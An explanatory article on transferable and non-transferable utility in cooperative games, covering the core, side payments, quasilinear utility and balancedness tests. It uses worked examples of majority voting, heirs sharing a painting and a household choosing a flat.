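# Transferable and non-transferable utility in cooperative games: how to choose between them and when the choice changes the answer

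## What the two kinds of game record

Cooperative game theory studies people, firms or states that can make binding agreements. A cooperative model describes what each group of participants could achieve by acting together, and leaves out the individual moves they would make to achieve it. Economists apply these models to markets, voting in committees, sharing the cost of joint projects such as an airport runway, and matching workers with employers or patients with donors.

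Utility is how much an outcome is worth to a person. In a game with transferable utility (a TU game), each group is described by one number, the total payoff its members can produce and then divide as they like, usually by paying each other money. In a game with non-transferable utility (an NTU game), there is no such total, so the modeller must specify which combinations of individual payoffs each group can reach.

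In *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, Kaneko and Wooders separate the description of a situation from the solution concept, the rule that picks out which outcomes to expect. The choice between TU and NTU is part of the description, but it can change the solution, even with only three voters and two options.

### From one number to a set of payoff lists

The players are numbered 1 to n, and N is the set of all players. A coalition is any group of players who can act together, such as {1, 3}, and N is called the grand coalition. A payoff list for a coalition has one number for each member.

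A TU game consists of N and a function v that assigns each coalition S a number v(S), its worth. The empty coalition has worth zero. Kaneko and Wooders also require that v(S) + v(T) be at most v(S ∪ T) when S and T have no member in common, so two such coalitions lose nothing by merging. A payoff list is feasible for S when its entries add up to no more than v(S). If v({1, 2}) = 10, players 1 and 2 can have (5, 5) or (9, 1). They can even have (12, −2), where player 2 pays 2 out of pocket, because the basic TU model sets no lower limit on payoffs.

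An NTU game replaces the number v(S) with a set V(S) of payoff lists. Suppose two flatmates must choose between two apartments, the first worth 7 and 3 to them and the second worth 2 and 6. Then V({1, 2}) contains (7, 3), (2, 6) and every list made by lowering one or both payoffs in either of these, because the usual convention is that people can always throw utility away. The list (5, 5) is not in the set, even though its entries add up to 10, as those of (7, 3) do. Neither apartment gives both flatmates at least 5, and they cannot transfer utility to each other.

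Any TU game fits into the NTU format. Take V(S) to be every payoff list for S whose entries sum to at most v(S):

V(S) = { a : Σ aᵢ ≤ v(S), summing over the members i of S }

Hart's *Classical Cooperative Theory I* describes these sets as half-spaces. With two players, the set is everything on or below a straight line of slope −1, so each unit one player gives up reaches the other in full. The edge of a general NTU set may curve, or it may have a few corners, as the flatmates' set does. "Non-transferable" is therefore a poor name, because the class of NTU games includes TU games. A theorem about all NTU games also holds for TU games, but a theorem about TU games often fails for NTU games in general.

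Older works use the terms games "with side payments" and "without side payments", where a side payment is a transfer of money or another divisible good on top of whatever else the players agree. Kaneko and Wooders point out that the first term involves two implicit assumptions. The rules must allow payments, and the players must value money so that a payment moves utility between them one for one. Neither assumption implies the other. For example, voters may value money in this way even though the law forbids buying votes, in which case the TU model does not fit them.

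### Blocking and the core

A coalition S blocks a payoff list a if its members, acting on their own, can all get more than a gives them, meaning that V(S) contains a list b with bᵢ > aᵢ for every member i of S. The core is the set of feasible payoff lists that no coalition blocks.

In a TU game, a division of v(N) is in the core exactly when the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). If some coalition received less, its members could leave, produce v(S), give each member what they had before and split the remainder. In an NTU game, Hart's condition is that the list of the members' payoffs must not lie in the interior of V(S). One has to check this for every coalition S, and adding up the payoffs is not enough to do so.

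The core tests stability and has little to do with fairness. If two players can produce 10 together and nothing alone, every split from (10, 0) to (0, 10) is in the core. With three or more players, the core may be empty, in which case, whatever the players agree on, some group could do better on its own.

### Three voters, with and without payments

Kaneko and Wooders consider three voters who choose between option x and option y by majority vote. Option x is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3, written as (10, 10, 0). Option y gives (0, 0, 15). These numbers are amounts of money, so voter 3 would pay up to 15 to have y instead of x.

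Any two voters form a majority and can impose either option. A voter alone is guaranteed only the value of the option they like less, which is 0 for every voter.

| Coalition | Total under x | Total under y | v(S), with payments | Lists it can secure, without payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 20 | 0 | 20 | (10, 10) or (0, 0) |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 15 | 15 | (10, 0) or (0, 15) |
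| {2, 3} | 10 | 15 | 15 | (10, 0) or (0, 15) |
| {1, 2, 3} | 20 | 15 | 20 | (10, 10, 0) or (0, 0, 15) |

With payments, the three voters can reach many agreements. For instance, they can reach (5, 5, 10) by choosing x and having voters 1 and 2 each pay 5 to voter 3. But none of these agreements is in the core, which requires a₁ + a₂ ≥ 20, a₁ + a₃ ≥ 15 and a₂ + a₃ ≥ 15. Adding the three conditions counts each voter twice, so the payoffs would have to total at least 25, and the best option yields a total of 20.

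Whatever the division, two of the voters can block it. If voter 3 receives anything, voters 1 and 2 together hold less than 20, so they can choose x and share the full 20. If voter 3 receives nothing, voter 1 or voter 2 holds 10 or less, and voter 3 can buy that vote for between 10 and 15, get y, and still gain. Bargaining can therefore return to where it started. From (10, 10, 0), voter 3 pays voter 1 11 to support y, which gives (11, 0, 4). Voter 2, left with nothing, pays voter 1 2 to return to x, which gives (12, 8, 0). Voter 3 then pays voter 2 9 to support y, which gives (0, 9, 6). Voters 1 and 2 both do better by returning to x without payments, at (10, 10, 0).

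If payments are banned and nothing else changes, option x is in the core, because any majority that replaced it would include voter 1 or voter 2, and that voter would fall from 10 to 0 with no compensation. Option y is not in the core, because voters 1 and 2 can block it by choosing x. The voters' preferences, including how much they value money, are the same in both versions, so the ban alone changes the result from no stable outcome to exactly one stable choice.

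A ban on payments does not always produce stability. In another example from Kaneko and Wooders, three voters divide one dollar by majority vote. A ban makes no difference because the vote itself moves the money. Whichever voter holds a positive share, the other two can vote it to themselves, so the core is empty with or without side payments. A modeller has to look at which payoffs players can already reach through the available options, because a ban on cash payments matters only if it makes some payoffs unreachable.

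### Weak core and strong core

Blocking, as defined above, requires every member of the coalition to gain. The outcomes that no coalition can block form the weak core, which is what Kaneko and Wooders, Hart and most other writers mean by "the core". The strong core also excludes any outcome where a coalition could make one member better off and none worse off.

In a TU game, requiring every member to gain is equivalent to requiring at least one to gain and none to lose. If one member can gain while the others' payoffs stay the same, that member can transfer a small part of the gain to each of the others, so that everyone gains.

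Without payments, the weak and strong cores can differ when someone is indifferent. If the alternative to x in the voting example is instead an option w with payoffs (10, 0, 5), voter 1 gets 10 either way. Starting from x, voters 1 and 3 could switch to w, which helps voter 3 and leaves voter 1's payoff unchanged. Starting from w, voters 1 and 2 could switch back to x, which helps voter 2 and again leaves voter 1's payoff unchanged. Both options are therefore in the weak core, since voter 1 never strictly gains from a switch, and the strong core is empty. Which core gives the better prediction depends on whether an indifferent person will go along with a change that benefits someone else. If the rules allowed payments, this question would not arise, because voter 3 could give voter 1 one of the five units.

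### What the numbers have to mean

An ordinal utility scale records only how a person ranks outcomes, so any change to the numbers that keeps their order, such as squaring positive numbers, describes the person equally well. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also have meaning. The standard cardinal scale is based on choices under risk. If someone is indifferent between getting outcome B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. Kaneko and Wooders note that only the unit and zero point of such a scale can be changed.

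In a transferable-utility (TU) game, utility must be measured in money. A player's utility for an outcome is the amount they would pay for it, and only the zero point can be chosen freely.

Suppose voter 3 values option y at an unspecified positive amount w instead of 15. Without payments, the size of w is irrelevant, because voter 3 prefers y whether w is 1 or 1,000. Voters 1 and 2 still prefer x, and x is in the core. With payments, w determines whether the core is empty. If w is 10 or less, voter 3 cannot gain by compensating an ally, and (10, 10, 0) is in the core. If w is above 10, the same addition as before shows that the payoffs would have to total at least 10 + w. The better option yields only 20, or w if w is larger than 20, so the core is empty. A survey of these voters' rankings would therefore be enough to analyse the game without payments, but not the game with payments.

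Rankings are enough for the NTU core because blocking compares each player's payoff only with that same player's payoff in another outcome. But if a coalition can use lotteries, such as a coin toss between two options, V(S) has to include the resulting average payoffs, and averages make sense only on a cardinal scale.

In a TU game, v({1, 3}) = 15 gives the range of divisions that voters 1 and 3 can reach by means of money. It does not imply that a unit of money feels the same to both. Critics have often read TU games as equating one person's satisfaction with another's because the games add up utilities, but Kaneko and Wooders call this a misunderstanding. The core does not need any such comparison either. Some rules for dividing the gains do compare one player's gains with another's, and they need a separate defence.

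### Where the models came from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the theory in 1944 with games that allow side payments. They assumed that everyone pursues money, that money is perfectly divisible and freely transferable, and that it can substitute for whatever satisfaction each person wants. They defined v(S) as the largest total that the coalition S could guarantee itself when all the other players try to hold that total down. Donald Gillies first explicitly defined the core in the 1950s, also for games with side payments, although von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used the idea.

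Researchers took an early interest in games without money, and in 1953 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published an abstract on games with ordinal utilities. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) introduced the general framework and carried over von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution concept, the stable set. A stable set is a set of outcomes in which none dominates another and every outcome outside the set is dominated by one inside it. One outcome dominates another if some coalition prefers it and can bring about its own part of it. According to Peters and Sudhölter (2012), in *Bezalel Peleg*, the main result was that every three-person zero-sum NTU game has a stable set. Peleg published the proofs in 1963.

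*The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) then extended the core to games with non-transferable utility. Aumann shares credit for the paper's basic ideas with Peleg. Its central step, described above, is to replace the number v(S) with a set of payoff lists.

That step brought a new difficulty. What a coalition can secure may depend on what outsiders do, and Aumann and Peleg distinguished two ways of defining it. Under the first, a coalition can secure a list of payoffs if it has one joint plan that delivers them whatever the outsiders do. Under the second, the coalition needs only a suitable reply to each thing the outsiders might do. The two definitions give the same number when side payments and randomised plans are allowed, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, but without side payments they can give different sets of payoff lists, and so different cores. The difficulty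 does not arise in situations such as a simple exchange of goods, where a coalition can trade what its members own and outsiders cannot interfere.

In TU games, which allow side payments, it is easy to show that the core is the same whether one looks for it among all the outcomes the grand coalition can reach, only among those that give each player at least what that player could get alone, or only among those that no other reachable outcome improves on for everyone. Aumann proved the same for games without side payments, but the proof requires the set of reachable outcomes to have flat faces, as it does whenever the players have finitely many strategies. Aumann also gives a three-player game in which the set has a curved edge and the equivalence fails.

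## Deciding whether utility can be transferred in a given case

The TU model fits a situation when people can pay each other and a payment moves utility between them one for one. A modeller can check this with four questions, taken in order:

1. Is there a divisible good, usually money, that people can pay with?
2. Do the rules allow payments, and can people hold each other to a promise to pay?
3. Does everyone value the good linearly, so that one more unit is worth the same to a person however much they already have?
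4. Does everyone hold enough of it to make the payments the model relies on?

A "no" to question 1 or 2 usually means that the modeller needs an NTU game. If the answer to question 3 is "no", rescaling people's utility numbers sometimes still makes the TU model fit. If only the answer to question 4 is "no", the TU model is right only for small payments.

### A rule and a preference

Question 2 is about the rules of the game, and question 3 is about people's preferences. If buying votes is banned, the voters in the earlier example pass question 3 but fail question 2.

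It is just as common for payments to be possible but utility not to be transferable. Suppose a family on a low income lives next to a bar that plays loud music at night. Either side may pay the other, and a court would enforce the deal. The family can afford to offer only 50 a month for quiet, but if it already had a right to quiet, it would want 300 a month to give it up. Utility is not transferable here because the amount of money that quiet is worth to the family depends on how much money it has.

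A model of a market has to include payment because payment is part of what trade means, but in a model of a vote, the modeller has to decide whether to include it. Kaneko and Wooders advise including side payments unless the rules totally prohibit them, because side payments can change the solution so much.

### Utility as worth plus money

The standard way to satisfy question 3 is quasilinear utility, which has the form u(x) + m. Here x is the outcome, such as the option a vote selects, m is the money a person gains or loses, and u(x) is what the outcome is worth to them in money. Kaneko (1976), in *Note on transferable utility*, showed that a person's preferences have this form if and only if they meet four conditions:

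- **T1.** The person can rank all combinations of an outcome and a sum of money, and the ranking is consistent.
- **T2.** With the outcome fixed, more money is better.
- **T3.** Some sum of money makes up for any change of outcome.
- **T4.** If the person is indifferent between two combinations, adding the same sum to both leaves them indifferent.

The proof constructs u directly. Suppose a nurse can work days or nights, and the reference point is the day shift with no extra pay. By T3, some bonus makes the night shift equally good. If that bonus is 30, then u(day) = 0 and u(night) = −30. T4 ensures that the bonus would still be 30 if the nurse were 1,000 richer, so a single number is enough. Nights with a bonus of 50 are therefore as good as days with a bonus of 20, and by T2 the nurse prefers them to days with a bonus of 10.

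T4 is the condition most likely to fail. A richer nurse might want 60 to work nights, because the extra money matters less and a normal night's sleep matters as much as before. Economists call it an income effect when a change in a person's wealth changes how they choose between outcomes. Kaneko and Wooders give a weaker version of T4 that allows income effects, under which the better outcome becomes more attractive as the person gets richer. Such preferences need not have the form u(x) + m, and in general they require an NTU game.

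Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that with three or more players, utility is unrestrictedly transferable if and only if each player's utility is linear in money. The result does not hold for two players. Suppose two players share 100. If player 1 gets x, let player 1's utility be x²/100 and player 2's be 100 − x²/100. An equal split gives them utilities of 25 and 75, and a 60–40 split gives them 36 and 64. Neither utility is linear, but the total is always 100 because the x²/100 terms cancel.

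This arrangement no longer works with a third player. If players 2 and 3 trade money while player 1's holding stays the same, one more unit is still worth the same to player 1. For utility to move one for one between players 1 and 2 at every division, one more unit must be worth that same amount to player 2, however much player 2 holds. Player 2's utility must therefore be linear in money, and the same argument applies to the other players.

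The two-player exception can apply to wage bargaining. Demuynck and Potoms (2018), in *Weakening transferable utility*, consider a worker and a firm who divide the price of one unit of output. Even if each extra dollar of pay is worth less to the worker than the last, the pair can have transferable utility if the worker's utility is the sum of a term for leisure and a term for pay, and the firm's profit is measured on a suitable scale.

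If agreements can involve chance, T1 to T4 are not enough. The nurse could satisfy all four and still prefer 40 for certain to a coin toss between 0 and 100. Kaneko and Wooders add risk neutrality so that u(x) + m also represents choices under risk. A risk-neutral person values a coin toss between two sums at their average. They defend this assumption for recurring situations, where each payment is small relative to income and people can borrow and save to even out good and bad periods. The defence is much weaker for a one-off deal such as the sale of a family business.

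### Having enough to pay

The basic TU model sets no lower limit on payoffs. Kaneko and Wooders consider this harmless when incomes are large compared with what is at stake. Income effects are also negligible then, so questions 3 and 4 often have the same answer.

Transferable utility is harder to justify in large games. To find a stable set, for instance, a modeller must consider divisions in which a few players take the whole gain, which could require payments that exceed players' budgets.

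Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, gives an example of two heirs to a painting that they may not sell. It is worth 100 to heir A and 80 to heir B, and cutting it in half would destroy its value. If A has plenty of money, A can keep the painting and pay B, which makes (50, 50) or (70, 30) possible. If A has only 20 in cash and B has none, the heirs can reach any division from (100, 0) to (80, 20), but they cannot reach (50, 50) by payment. TU then describes the heirs correctly only within this range, because v({A, B}) = 100 also allows divisions that they cannot carry out.

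### Why lotteries are not a substitute for payment

The heirs could also toss a coin for the painting. If they are risk-neutral, the toss is worth 50 to A and 40 to B. Without money, a lottery helps by adding payoffs between (100, 0) and (0, 80), which the heirs could not reach by giving the painting to one of them outright. They can also choose odds that equalise their gains. If A has a 4/9 chance of getting the painting and B has a 5/9 chance, the lottery is worth about 44.4 to each.

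With enough money, however, A could keep the painting and pay B 50, leaving each with 50. The lottery does worse because it sometimes gives the painting to B, who values it less. The rate at which a lottery transfers utility also depends on the object. For each ten percentage points of probability that A gives up, A loses 10 and B gains only 8. If the heirs also had a piano worth 40 to A and 60 to B, the same shift in a lottery for the piano would lose A 4 and gain B 6. Money would transfer utility at the same rate whatever the object.

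A modeller who includes lotteries in V(S) should therefore not treat the game as TU just because the set now has straight edges.

### When rescaling makes the TU model fit

If the utility numbers are ordinal and payoffs do not trade one for one, a modeller can also look for utility scales on which they do.

In Shubik's example of two traders, one good works as money for trader 2 but not for trader 1, who values it more when holding more of the other good. Their efficient trades, in which neither can gain unless the other loses, include payoffs of (16, 4), (2, 13) and (0, 16). These add up to 20, 15 and 16, so the pair has no single total to divide.

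That does not yet prove that TU fails. The efficient payoffs form a curve, called the Pareto frontier, and with two people a single downward-sloping curve can always be straightened by rescaling one person's utility. TU requires one rescaling per person that straightens every frontier the model will use, for every option, price or income it covers. Under Demuynck and Potoms's definition, TU holds if there are increasing functions g₁, g₂ and so on, the same in all circumstances, such that a payoff list is feasible exactly when g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂) + … is no more than some total, which may change with the circumstances.

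Two versions of a small problem illustrate the difference. Ana and Ben have 1,000 a month to share. They can live in a plain flat of quality 1, which is free, or a better flat of quality 2, which costs 400.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of quality times their own money. The frontier is u₁² + u₂² = 1,000 in the plain flat and u₁² + u₂² = 1,200 in the better flat. Both frontiers are curved, but rescaling by squaring each person's utility turns them into straight lines with slope −1. The pair then has a TU game in which the plain flat yields 1,000 and the better flat yields 1,200.

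This works even though both people have income effects. The better flat doubles quality, so each would give up half their money for it, and the richer person would pay more. But moving money from Ana to Ben lowers what Ana would pay by as much as it raises what Ben would pay. The total stays at 500, which is more than the rent of 400, so the better flat is efficient however they divide the money.

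Utility cannot be transferred if Ana feels as before but Ben cares only about money. Ana's utility is now quality times money, which gives the same ranking as the square root did, and Ben's is money alone. The table compares the two cases. For each division of money in the plain flat, it lists how much each person would need in the better flat to be just as well off as in the plain flat. The better flat is worth taking if the two amounts add up to less than 600.

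| Money in the plain flat (Ana, Ben) | Needed if both care about quality | Needed if only Ana cares |
|---|---|---|
| 900, 100 | 450 + 50 = 500 | 450 + 100 = 550 |
| 800, 200 | 400 + 100 = 500 | 400 + 200 = 600 |
| 700, 300 | 350 + 150 = 500 | 350 + 300 = 650 |

In the last column, the efficient flat depends on who has the money. The better flat can leave both better off if Ana has 900, but not if she has 700. The two frontiers cross at the payoffs (800, 200).

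If the two frontiers cross, no rescaling can straighten both. Suppose g₁ and g₂ did. The total would then be constant along each frontier, and because the frontiers share a point, it would be the same for both. But the plain flat's frontier contains (900, 100) and the better flat's contains (1,000, 100). Ben's payoff is the same at both points and Ana's is higher at the second, so the totals must differ. The modeller therefore has to use an NTU game whose set V({Ana, Ben}) combines what the pair can reach in each flat.

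### The general condition

Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, found the condition that separates these cases. They consider a household that buys private goods, such as clothes, and shared goods, such as a home. Fix the shared goods X and the prices p, and let a person spend an amount m on private goods as well as possible. TU holds for all prices and incomes if and only if there are utility scales on which each person i then gets

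α(X, p) · m + βᵢ(X, p)

The term βᵢ can differ from person to person, but α must be the same for everyone. Money may therefore be worth more in a better flat or when prices are low, as long as the increase is the same for all members. In the first case, α is the flat's quality for both people. In the second, it is the flat's quality for Ana but 1 for Ben. Quasilinear utility is the special case in which α does not depend on the outcome.

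With no shared goods, the condition reduces to an earlier result from Bergstrom and Varian's *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?* (1985). They showed that when people trade goods they own, TU requires utility of the form α(p) · m + βᵢ(p), known as the Gorman polar form. They also proved a local version, in which transferable utility near some efficient allocation requires preferences to have this form near the prices that support that allocation.

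The condition can hold without anything resembling money. Suppose two people have the same tastes, with utility equal to the square root of the product of their apples and loaves, and together own 9 apples and 4 loaves. In every efficient division, each holds apples and loaves in the ratio 9 to 4. If one has a share s of both goods, that person's utility is 6s and the other's is 6(1 − s), so the total is always 6. They can transfer utility by handing over apples and loaves in that ratio. Shubik noted this effect of similar tastes and thought it one reason TU might be a reasonable first approximation for a whole economy.

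Straight frontiers are not enough for transferable utility (TU) if their slope changes with prices. Chiappori and Gugl give an example of a couple who agree on how much of a shared good to buy, however they divide their money, but who each split their private spending differently. Say the wife spends half of her private budget on one good and the husband spends three quarters of his on it. By their formula, if the price of that good rises sixteenfold, the rate at which the couple can trade one person's utility for the other's changes by a factor of two. A TU model could describe this couple at one set of prices, but it could not be used to compare their situations before and after the price rise.

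Nor is it enough that frontiers never cross. Demuynck and Potoms take the frontiers u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂² = k, with one frontier for each value of k. They cannot cross, because each pair of payoffs gives only one k. Suppose g₁ and g₂ straightened them all:

- (1, 1) and (3, 0) both have k = 3, so g₁(1) + g₂(1) = g₁(3) + g₂(0).
- (3, 2) and (8, 1) both have k = 17, so g₁(3) + g₂(2) = g₁(8) + g₂(1).

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives g₁(1) + g₂(2) = g₁(8) + g₂(0). That would place (1, 2) and (8, 0) on the same frontier, but k is 7 at (1, 2) and 8 at (8, 0).

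Rescaling can also misrepresent attitudes to risk. If the square roots describe how Ana and Ben choose between lotteries, squaring them preserves their rankings of riskless outcomes but can change their rankings of lotteries. Gugl and Leroux call an economy "Almost TU" when the efficient choice does not depend on who gets what but the cardinal utilities rule out TU. A modeller can still use the rescaled total to find the efficient flat, but has to use the original curved frontier for any bargaining rule that depends on attitudes to risk.

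The same condition matters for the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. Medema (2020) distinguishes this from the stronger claim that they will reach the *same* outcome. The stronger claim requires utility to be "uniformly affine in private goods", which corresponds to a common α. It also requires that a lack of wealth not limit what people can offer.

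The family next to the bar meets neither requirement. Suppose the music is worth 200 a month to the bar. If the bar has the right to play it, the family's 50 is too little to buy quiet. If the family has the right to quiet, the bar would pay at most 200, which is less than the 300 the family would want. The legal right therefore decides whether there is music, even though bargaining costs nothing.

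### Adding up money is not adding up happiness

A TU game adds up amounts of money, so it does not equate one person's satisfaction with another's. Kaneko and Wooders prove that an outcome is efficient for a coalition exactly when its members' values u(x) add up to v(S). If the sum were less, the members could switch to an outcome with a higher total and use payments to make everyone better off. Each person compares only their own position before and after the switch, and nobody needs to care about the total.

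Shubik illustrates the distinction with two people who have two units of each of two goods to share. If x and y are the amounts of the goods a person receives, person 1's utility is a₁(x² + 2y) and person 2's is a₂(x⁴ + 3y). The multipliers a₁ and a₂ are unknown because nobody has said how one person's satisfaction compares with the other's. If both multipliers are 1, giving everything to person 2 maximizes the sum of utilities. If a₁ is 100 and a₂ is still 1, giving everything to person 1 maximizes it.

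The multipliers cancel when we measure value in units of good y. Two units of good x are worth 4/2 = 2 units of y to person 1 and 16/3 = 5⅓ units of y to person 2. If both have enough y to trade with, person 2 should buy good x, whatever a₁ and a₂ are.

Comparing people's happiness is therefore unnecessary when using v(S) to describe what a coalition can reach, identify its efficient outcomes, test whether it can block an agreement, or find a stable set. It is necessary for rules such as the nucleolus, which picks a division by weighing coalitions' dissatisfaction against one another. Treating a higher v(S) as better for society also requires such comparisons, because a poor person may offer little for lack of money rather than lack of need.

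### Common cases

The table applies the four questions to some familiar situations. The marriage entry relies on the condition for a common α. *Is utility transferable?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2015) turns one special form of that condition into a test for household spending data.

| Case | Condition that holds or fails | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions | Bidders pay in money. Linear value is plausible if the price is small relative to their wealth, and fails if budgets are tight. | TU for small purchases |
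| Votes | Voters may value money linearly, but the law bans buying votes. | NTU |
| Places at state schools | Families cannot pay for a place or compensate each other for giving one up. | NTU |
| Organs | Almost every country bans payment for kidneys. | NTU |
| Marriage | Spouses can share money, but utility transfers one for one only if α is the same for both. | TU if α is the same, otherwise NTU |
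| Wages | Employers pay in money, but taxes take part of each payment and minimum wages limit the terms. | TU if these are negligible, otherwise imperfectly transferable utility |

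## Checking whether a stable outcome exists

Side payments affect stability in two opposite ways. They let the grand coalition divide what it produces in more ways, so it can satisfy more people. They also let every smaller coalition do the same, so it can win over members who would otherwise refuse to join. Payments can create a stable outcome or destroy one, depending on which effect is larger.

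In the three-voter example, payments destroy the stable outcome because they let voter 3 buy an ally. Payments can also create a stable outcome where none existed. Suppose three musicians can play in duos or as a trio, and a musician who plays alone gets nothing. In each duo, the leader gets 2 and the accompanist gets 1. Musician 1 leads when playing with 2, musician 2 leads when playing with 3, and musician 3 leads when playing with 1. The trio would play musician 1's compositions, which is worth 5 to musician 1 and nothing to the others.

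Without payments, no arrangement is stable. If musicians 1 and 2 form a duo, the payoffs are (2, 1, 0), and 2 and 3 both gain by forming a duo instead. The payoffs are then (0, 2, 1), and 3 and 1 both gain by forming a duo. That changes the payoffs to (1, 0, 2), and 1 and 2 both gain by forming their original duo again. The trio is also unstable, because 2 and 3 get nothing from it and both gain by leaving to form a duo.

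With payments, musician 1 can give each of the others 1⅔ and keep 1⅔. Any two musicians then hold 3⅓, and a duo produces only 3, so nobody leaves. Payments also let a duo split its 3 in any way, but they help the trio more. If the trio were worth only 4, payments would not be enough, because any division of 4 would leave some pair with at most 2⅔, and that pair could leave to share 3.

In majority voting, allowing payments can remove a stable outcome but never create one. Kaneko and Wooders report Kaneko's 1975 result that, with payments, the core is non-empty only if one option gives every possible majority its highest total. The core then consists of that option with no payments made. The same option is stable when payments are banned, because if every member of a majority preferred another option, that majority's total would be higher there.

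### The test with payments

For a TU game, the modeller can ask how much money it would take to stop every coalition from leaving. This is a linear program, a problem of making a sum as small or as large as possible subject to linear conditions:

minimise a₁ + … + aₙ, subject to Σ aᵢ ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, summing over the members i of S

The grand coalition is one of the coalitions S, so the minimum total payoff is never below v(N). If it equals v(N), the payoffs that solve the problem are in the core, and if it is higher, the core is empty. For the three voters, the payoffs with the lowest total are (10, 10, 5), which add up to 25, but only 20 is available. An outside subsidy of 5 would therefore be just enough to make an agreement stable.

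Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, which gives a limit on the answer from the other side. Here the dual is:

maximise Σ λ(S) v(S) over all coalitions S, subject to λ(S) ≥ 0 and, for each player, weights λ(S) that add up to 1 over the coalitions containing that player

One can think of λ(S) as the share of the week for which coalition S operates. The condition is that every player works exactly one full week, divided among the coalitions they belong to. Weights that meet this condition are balanced, and a collection of coalitions is balanced if such weights exist for it. For the voters, each pair can operate for half the week:

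| Coalition | Weight | Voter 1's time | Voter 2's time | Voter 3's time | Weight × v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 10 |
| {1, 3} | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 7.5 |
| {2, 3} | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 7.5 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |

The pairs would produce 25 working part-time, more than the 20 the grand coalition produces working full-time. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem generalizes this comparison. It states that a TU game has a non-empty core if and only if Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights λ. Olga Bondareva proved it in 1963, and Shapley did so independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

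One half of the proof follows from adding up the core conditions. Suppose a is in the core, so the members of each S together receive at least v(S). Multiply each condition by λ(S) and add them up. The right side becomes Σ λ(S) v(S). On the left, each player's payoff appears once for every coalition containing that player, with weights that add up to 1, so the left side is a₁ + … + aₙ. This sum is at most v(N), so Σ λ(S) v(S) is too.

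The other half uses the duality theorem of linear programming. By that theorem, the two problems have the same best value if both have feasible solutions. The minimisation has one because large enough payoffs satisfy every coalition, and the maximisation has one because the grand coalition could operate alone all week. If no balanced weights give more than v(N), the maximum is v(N), so the minimum is also v(N) and the payoffs that achieve it are in the core.

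The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* describe a way to measure how far a game is from stability. Suppose any coalition that leaves loses ε. The smallest ε that makes some agreement stable defines the least core. Each pair of voters S would then need at least v(S) − ε to stay. Adding the three conditions gives 2 × 20 ≥ 50 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 3⅓. At ε = 3⅓, the division (8⅓, 8⅓, 3⅓) is stable. If a breakaway majority would lose more than 3⅓ by organising, the empty core may not matter much in practice.

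### How many conditions there are to check

There are infinitely many balanced weights, but a modeller needs to check only the minimal balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection. As *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) explains, there are finitely many of these, each giving one linear inequality. With three players, they are the grand coalition, the ways of splitting the players into separate groups, and the three pairs with half-weights. If merging never loses value, the pairs give the only condition that can fail:

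v({1, 2}) + v({1, 3}) + v({2, 3}) ≤ 2 v(N)

The voters fail this test because the left side, 20 + 15 + 15 = 50, is greater than the right side, 40. The musicians pass it, with 9 on the left and 10 on the right.

With four players, the collections become less obvious. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) gives the example of {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, with weights of ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔. Player 1 divides the week equally among the three pairs, and each of the others spends a third of it with player 1 and the rest in the group of three. The list grows quickly as players are added, and *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) reports that researchers have generated it for up to seven players.

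For a small game, it is easier to solve the linear program by computer. Ten players can form 1,023 coalitions, which a computer can handle easily, but thirty can form more than a billion. *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023) concludes that the Bondareva–Shapley theorem has had no useful algorithmic consequences. The theorem is mainly useful for proving that whole classes of games have a non-empty core.

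Markets are the standard example. Suppose traders own divisible goods and each values them by a concave function, meaning that an average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. For each coalition S, find the trades that give its members the highest total value, v(S). Then give each trader the average of the bundles they would hold in their coalitions, using balanced weights λ(S). Each trader's weights add up to 1, so these averages use exactly the goods that exist. By concavity, they are worth at least Σ λ(S) v(S) in total. The grand coalition can therefore match what any part-time arrangement produces, and the core is non-empty.

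The voters cannot do this because they cannot adopt half of option x and half of option y. When a model with payments has an empty core, an indivisible choice like this is a likely cause.

### Scarf's test without payments

An NTU game has no worths to add up, but the idea of a balanced collection still applies. Scarf's *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967) uses this condition: if every coalition in a balanced collection can reach its members' part of a payoff list, the grand coalition must be able to reach the whole list. In symbols, for every balanced collection B,

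⋂ V(S) ⊆ V(N), taking the intersection over the coalitions S in B

V(S) restricts only the payoffs of members of S, so whether a list of payoffs belongs to V(S) doesn't depend on what the other players get. Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core, provided that the sets V(S) include their boundaries, players can discard utility, and cooperation cannot give any player unlimited payoffs.

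The three-voter game passes when payments are banned. Any list a that all three pairs can reach, the grand coalition can reach too. If a₃ is above 0, both pairs that include voter 3 must choose y, so voters 1 and 2 get at most 0, and the grand coalition can reach a by choosing y. If a₃ is 0 or less, voters 1 and 2 get at most 10 each, and the grand coalition can reach a by choosing x. The collections that split the voters into separate groups also pass, because a voter alone can secure only 0.

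The list (10, 10, 5) shows why the two versions differ. With payments, every pair can reach its part of the list, since the pairs need 20, 15 and 15, but all three voters together cannot reach the whole list because they would need 25. Without payments, voters 1 and 3 cannot reach (10, 5) by themselves, so the grand coalition does not have to be able to reach the list.

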